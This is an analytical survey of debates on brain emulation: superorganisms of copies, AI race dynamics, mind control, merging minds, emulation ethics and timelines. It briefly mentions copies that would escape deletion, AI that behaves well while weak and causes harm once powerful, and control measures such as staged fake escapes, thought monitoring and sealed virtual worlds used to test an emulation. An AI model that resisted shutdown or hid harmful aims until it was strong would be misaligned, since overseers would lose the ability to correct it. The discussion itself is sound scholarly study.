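Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that publishing emulation technology would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. Many groups could then build emulations at about the same time on their own hardware, making it less likely that one would get far ahead in secret. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because publication would give any thief the software to run on stolen machines. Eckersley and Sandberg thought some arguments favoured the view that the computers can be secured, and tentatively recommended open scientific methods and free, open-source code.

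That recommendation covers methods and software and gives no reason to publish anyone's brain scan, which would let strangers run copies of that person. Nobody can take back published code if security turns out to be bad, so even someone who favours open research on all the earlier steps has a reason to settle the security question before publishing the last few. A government that keeps its code secret can still release it later if security turns out to be good.

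### How copies of one person could form a superorganism

Thieves and rival states have little reason to trust each other, but copies of the same person could have much better reasons. Shulman asked in 2010 what might happen among such copies.

Shulman started with an employer who saves an emulated worker at her best and copies her for each short task. The gain could be large because people tire, get bored and sleep. Suppose a programmer works eight hours out of twenty-four and averages two-thirds of her best pace. Copies who are always at their best and never sleep would get 4.5 times as much done on the same hardware. Shulman estimated a severalfold gain on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the employer could let a copy study the material, save her again and divide the work among copies of that version. The employer deletes each copy when she finishes, which a member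 of a superorganism would accept, but a copy who cared about her own survival would try to escape.

If emulations are willing to be deleted, a group can also experiment on them. It could educate a million copies of one person in different ways, use the best performers as templates for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but the group could include the few that helped in every later copy. Some of these would probably work only on the brain they were found in, so rivals with different templates could not use them.

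The group could test loyalty in the same way, by putting copies through psychological tests and staged temptations while monitoring their software. Later experience might still change the values of a copy that passed. To prevent this value drift, the group would delete each copy after a fixed time and start a fresh one from the tested state. It could then have as many members as it had computers, all with the same aims, and would not need a legal system to keep them cooperating.

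Many people would refuse to live like this, but a few who accept are enough for the argument to hold. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. As he admits, the question was about someone's future self, whereas members of a superorganism would have to die for copies who exist alongside them. He adds that people could make such a sacrifice without holding an unusual view of identity. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life.

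Competition would favor superorganisms. If wages only just cover the cost of hardware, a group that is 10 percent more productive can pay 10 percent more for computers, pricing out emulations who live on their wages. Superorganisms could also keep an invention profitable without patent law, because their members would not flood the market with copies of themselves. A government could ban superorganisms within its borders, but it might then fall behind a country that allowed them.

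In Shulman's example of war, two powers could each completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own population. For people who care about their own survival, attacking means a 90 percent chance of death. The members of a superorganism would see the same loss as no worse than the deletions of an ordinary working day. The superorganism could replace the lost members from saved copies as it built new hardware with the spoils of war, and it would need to double its numbers a little over three times to recover.

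A superorganism might still be deterred, because its members care about the group's aims, and a retaliatory strike that destroyed the saved copies, or left the group too weak to recover, would defeat those aims. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that threats of personal punishment would not work on such groups, so legal sanctions might have to target the group's goals or whoever created it. They also limit the military advantage to cases in which the group can ultimately recover. An enemy would therefore have to threaten the group's aims or its ability to recover, and might not know where all the backups were. Under Shulman's assumptions, two opposing superorganisms would be in an especially dangerous position, since each would gain by striking first.

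A superorganism could also strengthen a government against its own people. Shulman imagined billions of copies of one saved state filling an army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with one assigned to watch each of the remaining residents. Dictators today need soldiers who will obey and elites who will not turn on them. Bostrom and Shulman expect better methods of coordination to reduce that dependence, and they worry that peace between countries would suffer if governments could reliably prevent revolts against a war. Shulman thought the copies' loyalty could also protect a liberal constitution, or let mistrustful states inspect each other through joint teams of copies.

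### Hanson's reply and what survives it

Hanson's main objection, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, is that shared values do not guarantee coordination. Two equally loyal units can leave a bridge undefended because each thinks the other is guarding it. He also points out that evolution and human organizations produce strong loyalty mostly on a small scale. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. The parts of any large system adapt to different circumstances, and finding and removing every resulting difference in values could take a lot of resources.

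He thought that frequent resets would also reduce innovation. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps resetting to a single version gets the copy who is best on average, who may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman's suggestion of saving a copy again after she has learned something helps with a single task, but relying on it for years brings back the original problem, because a copy who learns more before the next reset also has more time for her values to change.

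Hanson was also sceptical about breeding for loyalty. He argued that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so breeding for more loyalty would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

He thought property rights, contracts and trade would be enough to achieve most of the economic gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and they did not need devotion to a superorganism to cope. An emulation could agree before being copied that her life would end when she could no longer pay for it. A society of emulations would need property law anyway to stop strangers from stealing and enslaving copies, and applying it among copies of one person would cost little more. He later added that all the workers in a given job might be copies of one highly trained emulation and would find it somewhat easier to coordinate,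 but he saw no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilization.

Hanson is largely right about ordinary work. If an employer controls the hardware and the law enforces the contract, it hardly matters whether a copy wants to be deleted for the good of the group. His later forecast includes much of what Shulman described. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, he expects employers to copy workers at their most productive age and to duplicate whole successful teams. Emulations would make short-lived copies of themselves, called spurs, which would work on a task for perhaps a couple of hours and then end. Emulations would spend most of their time among copies of themselves and of others from established families. The remaining dispute is mainly about how large a group of copies could become and how devoted its members would be.

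Hanson's reply is weakest on armies and police. No court can make a state honour a promise not to attack, and a contract does little to protect a government from a coup by its own soldiers. Loyalty that a government can test and reset would therefore be very useful. The loss of innovation would also matter less, because the government could reset its guards every day and leave research to other emulations. Hanson's objections about scale do not rule this out, since it would take only one state and a modest number of templates.

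However, uniformity also makes an army vulnerable. Bostrom and Shulman note that an enemy could experiment on exact copies to find a mind's psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack that works on every copy. An enemy that stole one soldier could test lies and arguments on her until one turned her, then use it on the entire army. A prudent government would guard its templates closely and use several of them, which would sacrifice some of the uniformity that made the arrangement attractive.

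Neither side has direct evidence. Shulman reasons from what copying would make possible, and Hanson from organisms and organizations that cannot copy minds. Together they make a plausible case for large, disciplined groups of copies in security work, but a much weaker one for a single superorganism that takes over the world. Even Shulman's account of how a singleton could form depends on agreements among several superorganisms.

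### A model of cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to finish first. They designed the model for AI projects but say it can apply to other technological races in which being first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each draws a capability at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When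 *µ* is high, capability decides the race and lowering safety helps little.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost comes in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. In those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The team has no reason to change course when gain and cost are equal, which gives

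*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. With *µ* set at 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

Merging five bitter rivals into two would lower the risk from 80 to 50 percent, and halving the enmity between those two would lower it to zero.

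The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their capabilities. If two teams with an enmity of 1 each learn their own capability, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent, and it stays at that level if they also learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More competitors usually increase the danger, but when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

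These results complicate the case for openness. Publishing emulation research could build trust and so reduce enmity, which is why Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries. But publication would also let more teams compete and show them how close their rivals are. Nobody can tell from the formulas alone which effect would be larger, because there is no known way to measure enmity between two governments on a scale from 0 to 1. The formulas are more useful for working out which changes would help than for estimating the chance of disaster.

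Some of the assumptions fit emulation fairly well. Developers could save time by skipping animal tests or by running an emulation before checking it for damage, and governments might well dislike the prospect of a rival's success. A large hardware overhang would also make being first valuable. If sufficient computing power were the last requirement to be met, early emulations would be few and expensive, and the runner-up would lose much less.

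The assumption that one careless project brings disaster on everyone is harder to apply to emulations. Shulman and Armstrong feared AI systems that would behave well while they were weak and cause great harm once they were powerful. An early emulation would be a copy of a particular human, perhaps thinking more slowly than the original. If its makers botched the work, the main victim would probably be the emulation, whose suffering the model does not include. A wider catastrophe would need something more, such as millions of fast copies or an altered mind with control of weapons. The model fits drugs and embryo selection even less well, because there is no point at which one side wins, and coming second is worth nearly as much as coming first.

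The advantage of developing emulations first also depends on what technology rivals already have. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations will probably never be competitive with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. If so, a state with advanced AI would have little to fear from a rival's first emulations and less reason to cut corners to develop its own. Shulman's worries about copied soldiers and one-sided military leads would still apply, but mostly to AI.

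Teams in the model also cannot make binding agreements, but Armstrong and colleagues say that real teams might agree to be more careful than the race would otherwise allow. Shulman and Armstrong explain why such an agreement would be hard to enforce for AI. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialized plants, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every member country. Other states can punish a country after it breaks a nuclear agreement, but a secret AI project might make its owner strong enough to ignore them. Emulation should be easier to police at first, because scanning a whole human brain would take a great deal of specialized microscopy. That advantage would end once someone finished a usable scan, because the scan is a file that can be copied.

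## Ethical and political arguments about enhanced, connected and emulated people

Armstrong and colleagues took the motives of their racing teams as given and asked how much safety the teams would sacrifice. Other writers worry about motives. Some doubt that people who become much cleverer will be decent enough to use their new abilities safely. Others fear that a government could use brain implants to keep its subjects loyal forever, or that developers would have to mistreat emulations to make them safe.

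### Whether better morals must come before better minds

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend an argument they first made in 2008. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups whose members all knew each other and had only simple tools, but modern technology lets people affect the whole planet. Doing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good, and scientific progress gives more and more people the means of mass killing. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want to use them. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so increase the danger, until someone finds a biological way to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Persson and Savulescu call this moral bioenhancement, and in 2008 they thought it should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective.

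This remedy is demanding, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people could each carry out a mass killing, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent a year. If a million people had the means, about 100 would try each year. A treatment that halved everyone's chance of trying would cut the risk in the first case to about 5 percent a year, but would still leave about 50 attempts a year in the second.

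In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist Harris (2010) recognised this weakness. A treatment that only reduces malevolence cannot eliminate a danger that one remaining villain could cause. But his own remedy, better science for defence, has the same problem. If there were 100 attempts a year, defences would have to stop 99.9 percent of them to allow only one success per decade.

Harris also called it absurd to say that harming is easier than helping. A gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, but a passenger who tackled a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but never get the chance to save that many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes one card. The World Health Organization needed ten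 years of work across every country to eradicate smallpox, while English settlers had spread it with infected blankets. Persson and Savulescu are right that harming is easier, but whether cleverer people would be more dangerous depends on whether defences keep up with attacks, and cleverer people would improve both.

Harris hopes that enhanced scientists could protect people. They might develop a vaccine against an engineered disease in time, and could also work on threats unrelated to anyone's character, such as asteroids and natural epidemics. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that one incompetent person could cause a disaster as easily as a wicked one. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, adds that intelligence is especially useful against dangers that people must foresee because waiting to learn from a first mistake would be disastrous. Persson and Savulescu accept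 that incompetence is dangerous too. They say only that better morals are necessary for safety, not that they would be enough.

A delay would also have drawbacks. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, took Persson and Savulescu to imply that society should slow scientific progress until it understands moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, point out that this would also delay moral enhancement, which will take a lot of science to find. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never asked for a delay. They had said that faster science was worse in one respect, not that it was worse overall, and they want research on cognitive and moral enhancement to proceed together. The remaining disagreement is much smaller and mostly about how to divide research effort. Persson and Savulescu also admit that moral bioenhancement techniques are not imminent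 and may come too late.

The case for moral enhancement is stronger where ordinary indifference causes the harm. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* lists climate change and antibiotic resistance among the dangers made worse by people's reluctance to change their behaviour. A modest rise in average altruism could do a lot to reduce harms that add up from billions of small choices, even though it would do little to stop a handful of would-be mass murderers.

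### Freedom, and who would choose the motives

Harris's deeper objection is that if a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, people would no longer be free to choose to do right, and he sees no virtue in doing what one must. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He also doubts that any treatment could be precise enough. A strong aversion to someone who has tortured a friend is part of a decent person's morality, and a drug that weakened aversions to other races might weaken that one too. Racism also rests partly on false beliefs, which education can correct.

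Persson and Savulescu reply that if freedom is compatible with our choices having causes, a treatment that causes better choices does not reduce it. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines our choices, no treatment can be fully effective, so some freedom always remains. A kind person finds cruelty psychologically impossible, and nobody thinks this makes her a robot. Education that corrects people's beliefs may not be enough, because people often know what is right and fail to do it.

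This is a good answer to the worry about free will, but it doesn't address the political worry. A person has an interest in deciding what others do to her brain, whether or not her choices have causes. A voluntary programme would probably miss the people it most needed to reach, which is why Persson and Savulescu were drawn to compulsion.

Someone would also have to decide which motives to strengthen. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) raises the problem that the designers and their policies would themselves be morally deficient. This objection isn't decisive, because flawed people can make rules that are better than their own conduct, as when smokers vote for a smoking ban. But a government that could alter motives might choose to strengthen obedience rather than fairness.

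Governments acting separately would probably also favour enhancing intelligence over altruism. A country benefits from cleverer engineers whatever its neighbours do. But if a government makes its citizens less hostile to foreigners, much of the benefit goes to the foreigners, and the government may fear that it has weakened the country.

### Interfaces as instruments of rule

Totalitarian governments have not lasted long so far. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, they have typically fallen to war, resistance or failed succession. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, considers whether future ones could last much longer. In an excerpt on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, and that Deng Xiaoping relaxed Mao's system after Mao died. Caplan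 thinks a regime's longevity depends mainly on succession. It needs heirs as committed as its founders, but as long as freer countries exist, potential heirs will see how people live there and may lose faith.

A totalitarian world government would not have this problem. On Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that one will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also warned that people who look to world government for protection against global catastrophes could help bring one about. Anyone who proposes a singleton, as Bostrom did, has to answer this objection.

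In *A new x-risk factor*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rafferty (2020) argues that brain-computer interfaces could make a dictatorship permanent even without a world government. A device that reads brain activity could expose officials who hide their doubts. A device that stimulates the brain could punish a disloyal thought as it occurred, or produce affection for the leader and suppress anger at the state. These devices would prevent rebellion, and nuclear weapons would deter invasion. In his journal article, Rafferty (2021) adds that dictators would have more reason to become totalitarian if mind control were cheap.

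The 2020 essay estimates the risk for the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced interfaces become widespread | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use them to control their people | 30% | 70% |
| Totalitarian rule spreads worldwide | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches everyone | 90% | 95% |
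| It lasts indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
| **All five** | **about 0.9%** | **about 5.4%** |

Rafferty offers these guesses only as a rough guide. He calls the first column conservative, but 90 percent is a very confident estimate for a regime lasting forever with the help of devices nobody has built. If the second step has a 3 percent chance and the last a 50 percent chance, the total falls to about 0.05 percent.

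Rafferty's main point, which does not depend on these numbers, is that if democracies can fall and dictatorships cannot, every country will eventually be a dictatorship. Suppose each free country has a 0.5 percent chance per year of falling. If no dictatorship ever ends, half of the free countries will have fallen after about 140 years, and only 8 percent will still be free after 500. If each dictatorship instead has a 1 percent chance per year of becoming free, the share of free countries settles at two-thirds. With a 0.1 percent chance, it settles at one-sixth. The trend could therefore be alarming even if some dictatorships ended, but they would have to last far longer than they have so far.

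### Doubts about mind control

Current implants record about 1,000 neurons, and decoding a few words that a cooperative patient intends to say is much easier than finding a secret opinion in someone who wants to hide it. Errors would also be a problem. Suppose that in a country of 10 million, one person in 1,000 is plotting against the government, and a scan classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It would catch 9,900 of the 10,000 plotters but also flag about 99,900 loyal citizens. A regime that punished everyone flagged would make many new enemies. Repeated scans would help only if they did not keep misclassifying the same people.

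Scale is another difficulty. The 2020 essay describes control of about a fifth of a population, which would be 10 million people in a country of 50 million. If the devices need brain surgery, surgeons operating on 1,000 people a day would take 27 years. Rafferty expects devices to become cheap and less invasive, and a government might also take over implants that people had bought for themselves. But high-quality devices that both read and stimulate the brain may always need surgery, and regulators could keep it rare.

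A ruler might need to control only generals, security chiefs and would-be successors, since coups usually come from them. At ten operations a day, surgeons could put implants in 5,000 such people in 500 days. This smaller version of Rafferty's scenario is more plausible than the control of whole populations, and it addresses the succession problem that Caplan considers decisive.

It would not fully solve that problem, because the ruler would still die. Someone would have to take over the controls, and the technicians who adjusted everyone else's loyalty would be well placed to seize power. An emulated ruler who did not age, or guards reset daily like those in Shulman's superorganisms, would make a regime more durable than implants alone would.

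Foreign enemies could also attack the devices. Rafferty suggests that cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses might free people from implants. The implants would be hard to shield from a pulse, because a metal enclosure that blocked it would also cut the device off from its network. A ruler who feared such attacks would hesitate to put implants in his own officers. Rafferty is less hopeful about keeping the technology from dictators. An interface needs no rare material that inspectors could track, as they can with enriched uranium, and a foreign government could buy a consumer device and copy it.

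Rivalry between states could lead armies to adopt implants before any dictator demanded them. In a 2017 article in *Nature*, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues worried about an arms race in mental augmentation, and reported that staff at American defence and intelligence research agencies had discussed enhancing soldiers and analysts. They wanted strict regulation of military neurotechnology and said any moratorium should be global. Once officers had accepted implants to keep up with a rival state, a later government could use them to check the officers' loyalty.

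### Merging minds

Interfaces could also connect people to each other. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe joining two or more brains until each person can consciously recall whatever the others know. Their argument starts from the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut it, the patient can end up with what look like two separate minds. Sotala and Valpola infer that enough connections between two brains would merge two minds into one.

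They think the best route would be an exocortex, an artificial extension that learns to work with the brain over months or years. They argue that all areas of the cortex process information in much the same way, because an area that normally handles sound can learn to handle vision if surgeons reroute the nerves early in life. Neighbouring areas also influence which of several competing interpretations gets attention. An exocortex that followed the same rules could take part in that competition, and two people could then link their exocortices. As the original brain aged, more and more of a person's mind might move into the device, which would be a gradual form of uploading without slicing up the brain.

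Sotala and Valpola estimate that merging minds would take at least millions of connections. The experimental implant they cite had 96 electrodes. Going from 1,000 connections to a million takes ten doublings, and matching the corpus callosum takes nearly eighteen. They consider this merely a matter of scaling up, which seems too optimistic because each new thread can damage tissue, and adding connections does not ensure that they reach useful neurons. The comparison with split brains is also weaker than it looks, because the two halves of a brain develop together, whereas two adults have each spent decades learning their own ways of representing the world.

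Two emulations would be easier to connect than two biological brains, since linking their neurons would only require changing software. Nobody knows which links would produce a sane mind, but if the emulations were willing, researchers could delete failures and repeat the experiment. Hanson's doubt that brains can tolerate much rearrangement also applies here.

If merging minds worked, it could remove some of the distrust that drives races. Two people who shared every thought could not easily cheat each other, and a group that merged completely would have no free riders. Sotala and Valpola suggest that a mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might merge with one devoted to Sweden's, so that neither could later break their agreement. But an enemy could build a mind with false information or hidden aims and send it to join such a group. Hostile powers, whose mergers would be the most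 valuable, would therefore need to trust each other before merging.

Merging could also become hard to refuse. If merged minds were better workers, employers would copy them more often than they copied people who wanted to remain separate. Sotala and Valpola think that much of humanity might stop caring about personal identity over time. They also ask, without answering, whether merging could set off an arms race and whether forcing someone to merge would be murder. They doubt that a ban would work if merging were very useful and hard to detect.

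### What developers would owe to emulations

The law already protects people enhanced with drugs or implants, but it might not protect an emulation. Sandberg's 2014 paper *Ethics of Brain Emulations* stressed how vulnerable an emulation would be. Anyone with access to the computer could change, delete or copy it, and it might never know. The first emulations would probably also be defective, and they might be in pain or confused without being able to say so.

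Researchers will face a milder form of this problem with animals. Sandberg proposed a "principle of assuming the most", under which researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If an experiment on a real mouse would require pain relief, so would the same experiment on an emulated mouse. Some of these duties would be easier in software, because researchers could switch off the neurons that produce suffering.

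The principle may sometimes protect software that feels nothing, but following it demands little when the emulated animal is a mouse. It demands much more for human emulations, because nobody may run painful trials on a person without consent, or kill her if a trial goes badly. Developers who followed the principle could not keep running and deleting faulty human emulations until one worked.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explores this conflict through an imaginary case, Emma the Emulation. In 2080, a company builds Emma by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers. Her mind is incoherent at first, and she can think clearly only after constant adjustments over the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity. Governments then require the company to prove that she is safe, so it stages fake escapes to see what she would do if free. Whenever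 she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, alters her and tests her again. It finally sells copies of her to the public, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

Several of the wrongs that Bradley and Saad identify are standard safety measures.

| What the company does | How it helps with safety | What it would be if done to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes versions that misbehave | Leaves only versions that pass the tests | Killing |
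| Makes her believe she has escaped | Shows how she acts when she feels free | Deception |
| Removes unwanted beliefs and goals | Prevents rebellion | Brainwashing |
| Monitors her thoughts | Reveals hidden plans | Surveillance |
| Keeps her in a sealed virtual world | Prevents escape | Imprisonment |
| Limits her ability to improve herself | Keeps her weaker than her controllers | Stunting |

They add that the company wrongs Emma by creating her for its own purposes, making her suffer, using her labour without fair pay and giving her no political voice. It would also have to show that it was not harming her in ways no human has experienced. They don't claim a real emulation would suffer all of this, but they think it would be hard to make one safe without doing some of it.

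### Whether the company could justify itself

The company might say that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not have existed without the tests. Bradley and Saad reply that a benefit does not normally cancel a wrong. A person who steals $1,000 from a colleague wrongs her even if he once helped her get a large raise. A pleasant life for the final Emma also cannot compensate the earlier versions that the company deleted.

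The company might instead give Emma values that make her welcome the treatment. Bradley and Saad discuss a thought experiment by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want nothing more than to dive into the Sun for science. Even if building Sun Probe were acceptable, Emma's case differs because she does not begin with such values. The company has to instil them using the same methods that need her consent, and it cannot inform her properly while it is deceiving her.

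Consent is less of a problem if the emulation is a faithful copy of one person. A volunteer could agree to the tests before the scan, and the copy would remember agreeing. People would also already know her character, so developers would have less reason to rebuild her values from scratch. Her consent would not be perfect, because the copy might change her mind and the original could not foresee everything that might go wrong. Still, these advantages are a substantial reason to prefer copies of particular volunteers to composites like Emma. Schons, however, expects the first human emulations to be composites.

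The company's last defence is that if it treats Emma well, a less scrupulous rival will get there first and treat its own emulations worse. Bradley and Saad object that companies create this pressure by accepting the argument, and that it would disappear if they all rejected it. That is true, but a company still faces the pressure if its rivals accept the argument. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with most of the harm falling on emulations that have no part in the decision. It is a reason for a binding agreement on how to treat emulations, which companies might welcome if it raised everyone's costs equally.

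### If software cannot be conscious

None of this wrongs Emma if she has no experiences and no interests of any other kind. Some philosophers think that consciousness depends on biology and that a simulated brain could not feel pain, just as a simulated storm cannot make anyone wet. Integrated information theory arguably also rules out consciousness in ordinary computers, because it ties consciousness to a machine's physical structure rather than to the program it runs.

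Bradley and Saad find these views poorly supported and note that they are not especially popular. In a 2020 survey, about 50 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, while 22 percent rejected it or leaned against it. In another survey, 67 percent of consciousness researchers thought that machines could be conscious, and 12 percent thought they could not. The question remains open, and neither surveys nor an emulation's own testimony can settle it. A faithful copy of a human brain would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because it would reproduce whatever makes humans say so.

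Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to give at least a 50 percent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1 percent chance that her interests matter at least as much as an ordinary human's. They argue that even 1 percent is far more risk than society lets airlines impose on passengers, so the company would still have to justify what it does.

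In their story, the tests on groups of copies last about 10 billion subjective years. A 1 percent chance that those years matter gives an expected 100 million years of mistreated life, or more than a million human lifetimes. Even a 0.01 percent chance gives a million years. The expected mistreatment therefore depends less on the exact probability than on the amount of testing in the story. A developer with scarce computing power could not run so many tests. This is another reason to want emulation to arrive before a large hardware overhang builds up, and to limit how many copies a developer may run before it knows whether they suffer.

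It would also be a mistake to assume too readily that emulations are conscious. If they are not, a person whose brain is destroyed for uploading dies, even though the software behaves as if she survived. A law that gave votes and property to every copy could then move wealth and power from people to programs that feel nothing. If emulations went on to displace humans, the result would be Bostrom's society with no one to enjoy it, even if no mind had ever been split into modules. Precautions against cruelty, such as switching off pain and saving copies instead of deleting them, would do much less harm than these mistakes if they turned out to be unnecessary.

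## Cost models and expert forecasts of when brain emulation arrives

How soon anyone needs rules for emulations like Emma depends on when the first one can be built. Treaties take years to negotiate, so governments also need to know how much warning they will get. It also matters whether emulations arrive before or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do virtually all the cognitive work people do. If AGI comes first, emulations will enter an economy that AI already dominates, and AI may have helped to build them.

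### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg's 2014 model included the usual requirements of computing power, scanning and neuroscience, and added a project rich enough to pay for the computers. Nobody could firmly date any of these, so he used Monte Carlo simulation. He gave each requirement a range, had a computer pick values at random, and noted when the last requirement was met. He repeated this 100,000 times to get a spread of dates.

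Sandberg's model assumed a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Serious work on scanning would begin within the next 30 years and take roughly ten years. The range for neuroscience was much broader, because researchers cannot tell how hard the problem is until they have solved a good part of it. Sandberg projected the price of computing by fitting curves to past data and letting them eventually level off. Earlier versions of the model used an older set of price data, and he reported both results.

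| | Newer price data | Older price data |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Arrives before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Computing never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Computing is the last obstacle | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience is the last obstacle | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning is the last obstacle | 8% | 17% |

Changing the price data moved the median by only five years, but it raised the share of runs that never reach emulation from 20 to 51 percent. The dates exclude those runs, and counting them as failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50 to 40 percent on the newer data. Sandberg warned against treating the 20 percent as a real probability, and his model assumes that neuroscientists can solve their part of the problem.

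The model also gives a rough estimate of the hardware overhang. When computing is the last technology to be ready, $1 million buys at most one emulation at the start. When scanning or neuroscience is last, the most common results are below 1,000 emulations, but a quarter of runs reach several billion or more, and a tenth reach at least 10¹⁶. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme runs. He said the whole model largely combined his own guesses, so it is mainly useful for showing which guesses affect the results most.

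Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the Next Half-Century*, had taken a different approach the year before. They built four scenarios from the two questions they found hardest to answer: whether engineers would develop tiny probes that gather data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They thought the most likely scenario was that emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. The probes still do not exist. The scenarios also separate culture from technology too neatly, because a competitive culture could lead governments to fund emulation and so bring it about sooner.

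### Estimates for flies, mice and people

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website accompanying their report, defines a minimal emulation as a model that includes nearly all of the brain's neurons, takes its wiring from an accurate map of the connections, distinguishes between types of cell, and runs on the timescale at which neurons fire. The definition does not mention learning, although Schons, who led the project, includes changes in the wiring on his own list of necessary parts. A forecast of "the first human emulation" could therefore refer to a mind that can hold a job or to one that cannot remember the start of a conversation.

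Schons gives these estimates, which he calls optimistic:

| Brain | Neurons | Cost of first emulation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | 100,000 to 140,000 | about $100 million | in 3 to 8 years |
| Mouse | 70 million | about $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | 86 billion | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s |

The estimates for mouse and human emulations assume that the work on smaller brains succeeds. Schons adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that a mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer. His range for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to almost the end of the century.

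In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion, nearly all of it to pay people to check the software's tracing of neurons. Schons now thinks it could be done for about $100 million, because new software could do most of the checking. If he is right, the estimate has fallen by a factor of at least 70 in about three years. His figures for humans are less settled. He expects the first human connectome alone to cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, which is more than he allows for the entire human emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) has the same mismatch, since it gives $100 billion for a human connectome but $10 billion or more for an emulation. The lower figures make sense only if scanning becomes much cheaper over the next two decades.

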